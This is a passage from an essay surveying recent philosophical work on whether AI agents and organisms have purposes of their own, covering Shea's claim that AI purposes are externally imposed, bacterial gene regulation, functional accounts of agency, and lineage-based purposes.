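Even a system that reliably acted on Maya's goals might not have made them its own. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that AI agents and organisms, unlike rocks, have purposes, but that the purposes of today's AI agents are externally imposed. Shea says this is true even when an AI system starts pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. The argument doesn't limit purposes to living things, and Shea sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop their own. But people could choose to keep building them as tools.

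*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) makes a similar distinction. One of its examples is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually means that oxygen will soon run out. The bacteria can evolve to weaken this response if the association reverses. The paper treats constraints like this response as products of the organism's own organisation, whereas an artificial system's organisation serves an objective that somebody specified.

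*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) draws the boundary elsewhere, defining an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted differently, and explicitly includes artificial systems. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI agents can now represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. Shea could answer that a system may revise its goals by standards its developers imposed. But people also revise their goals by standards evolution and upbringing gave them, so an outside origin doesn't by itself show that a purpose isn't one's own.

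There is also a challenge from biology. In *Whose purposes?*, González de Prado Salas argues that the purposes evolution produces belong to lineages, not to individual organisms. If so, the purpose of burying nuts belongs to a lineage of squirrels, and evolution alone can't explain how it could be an individual squirrel's goal.
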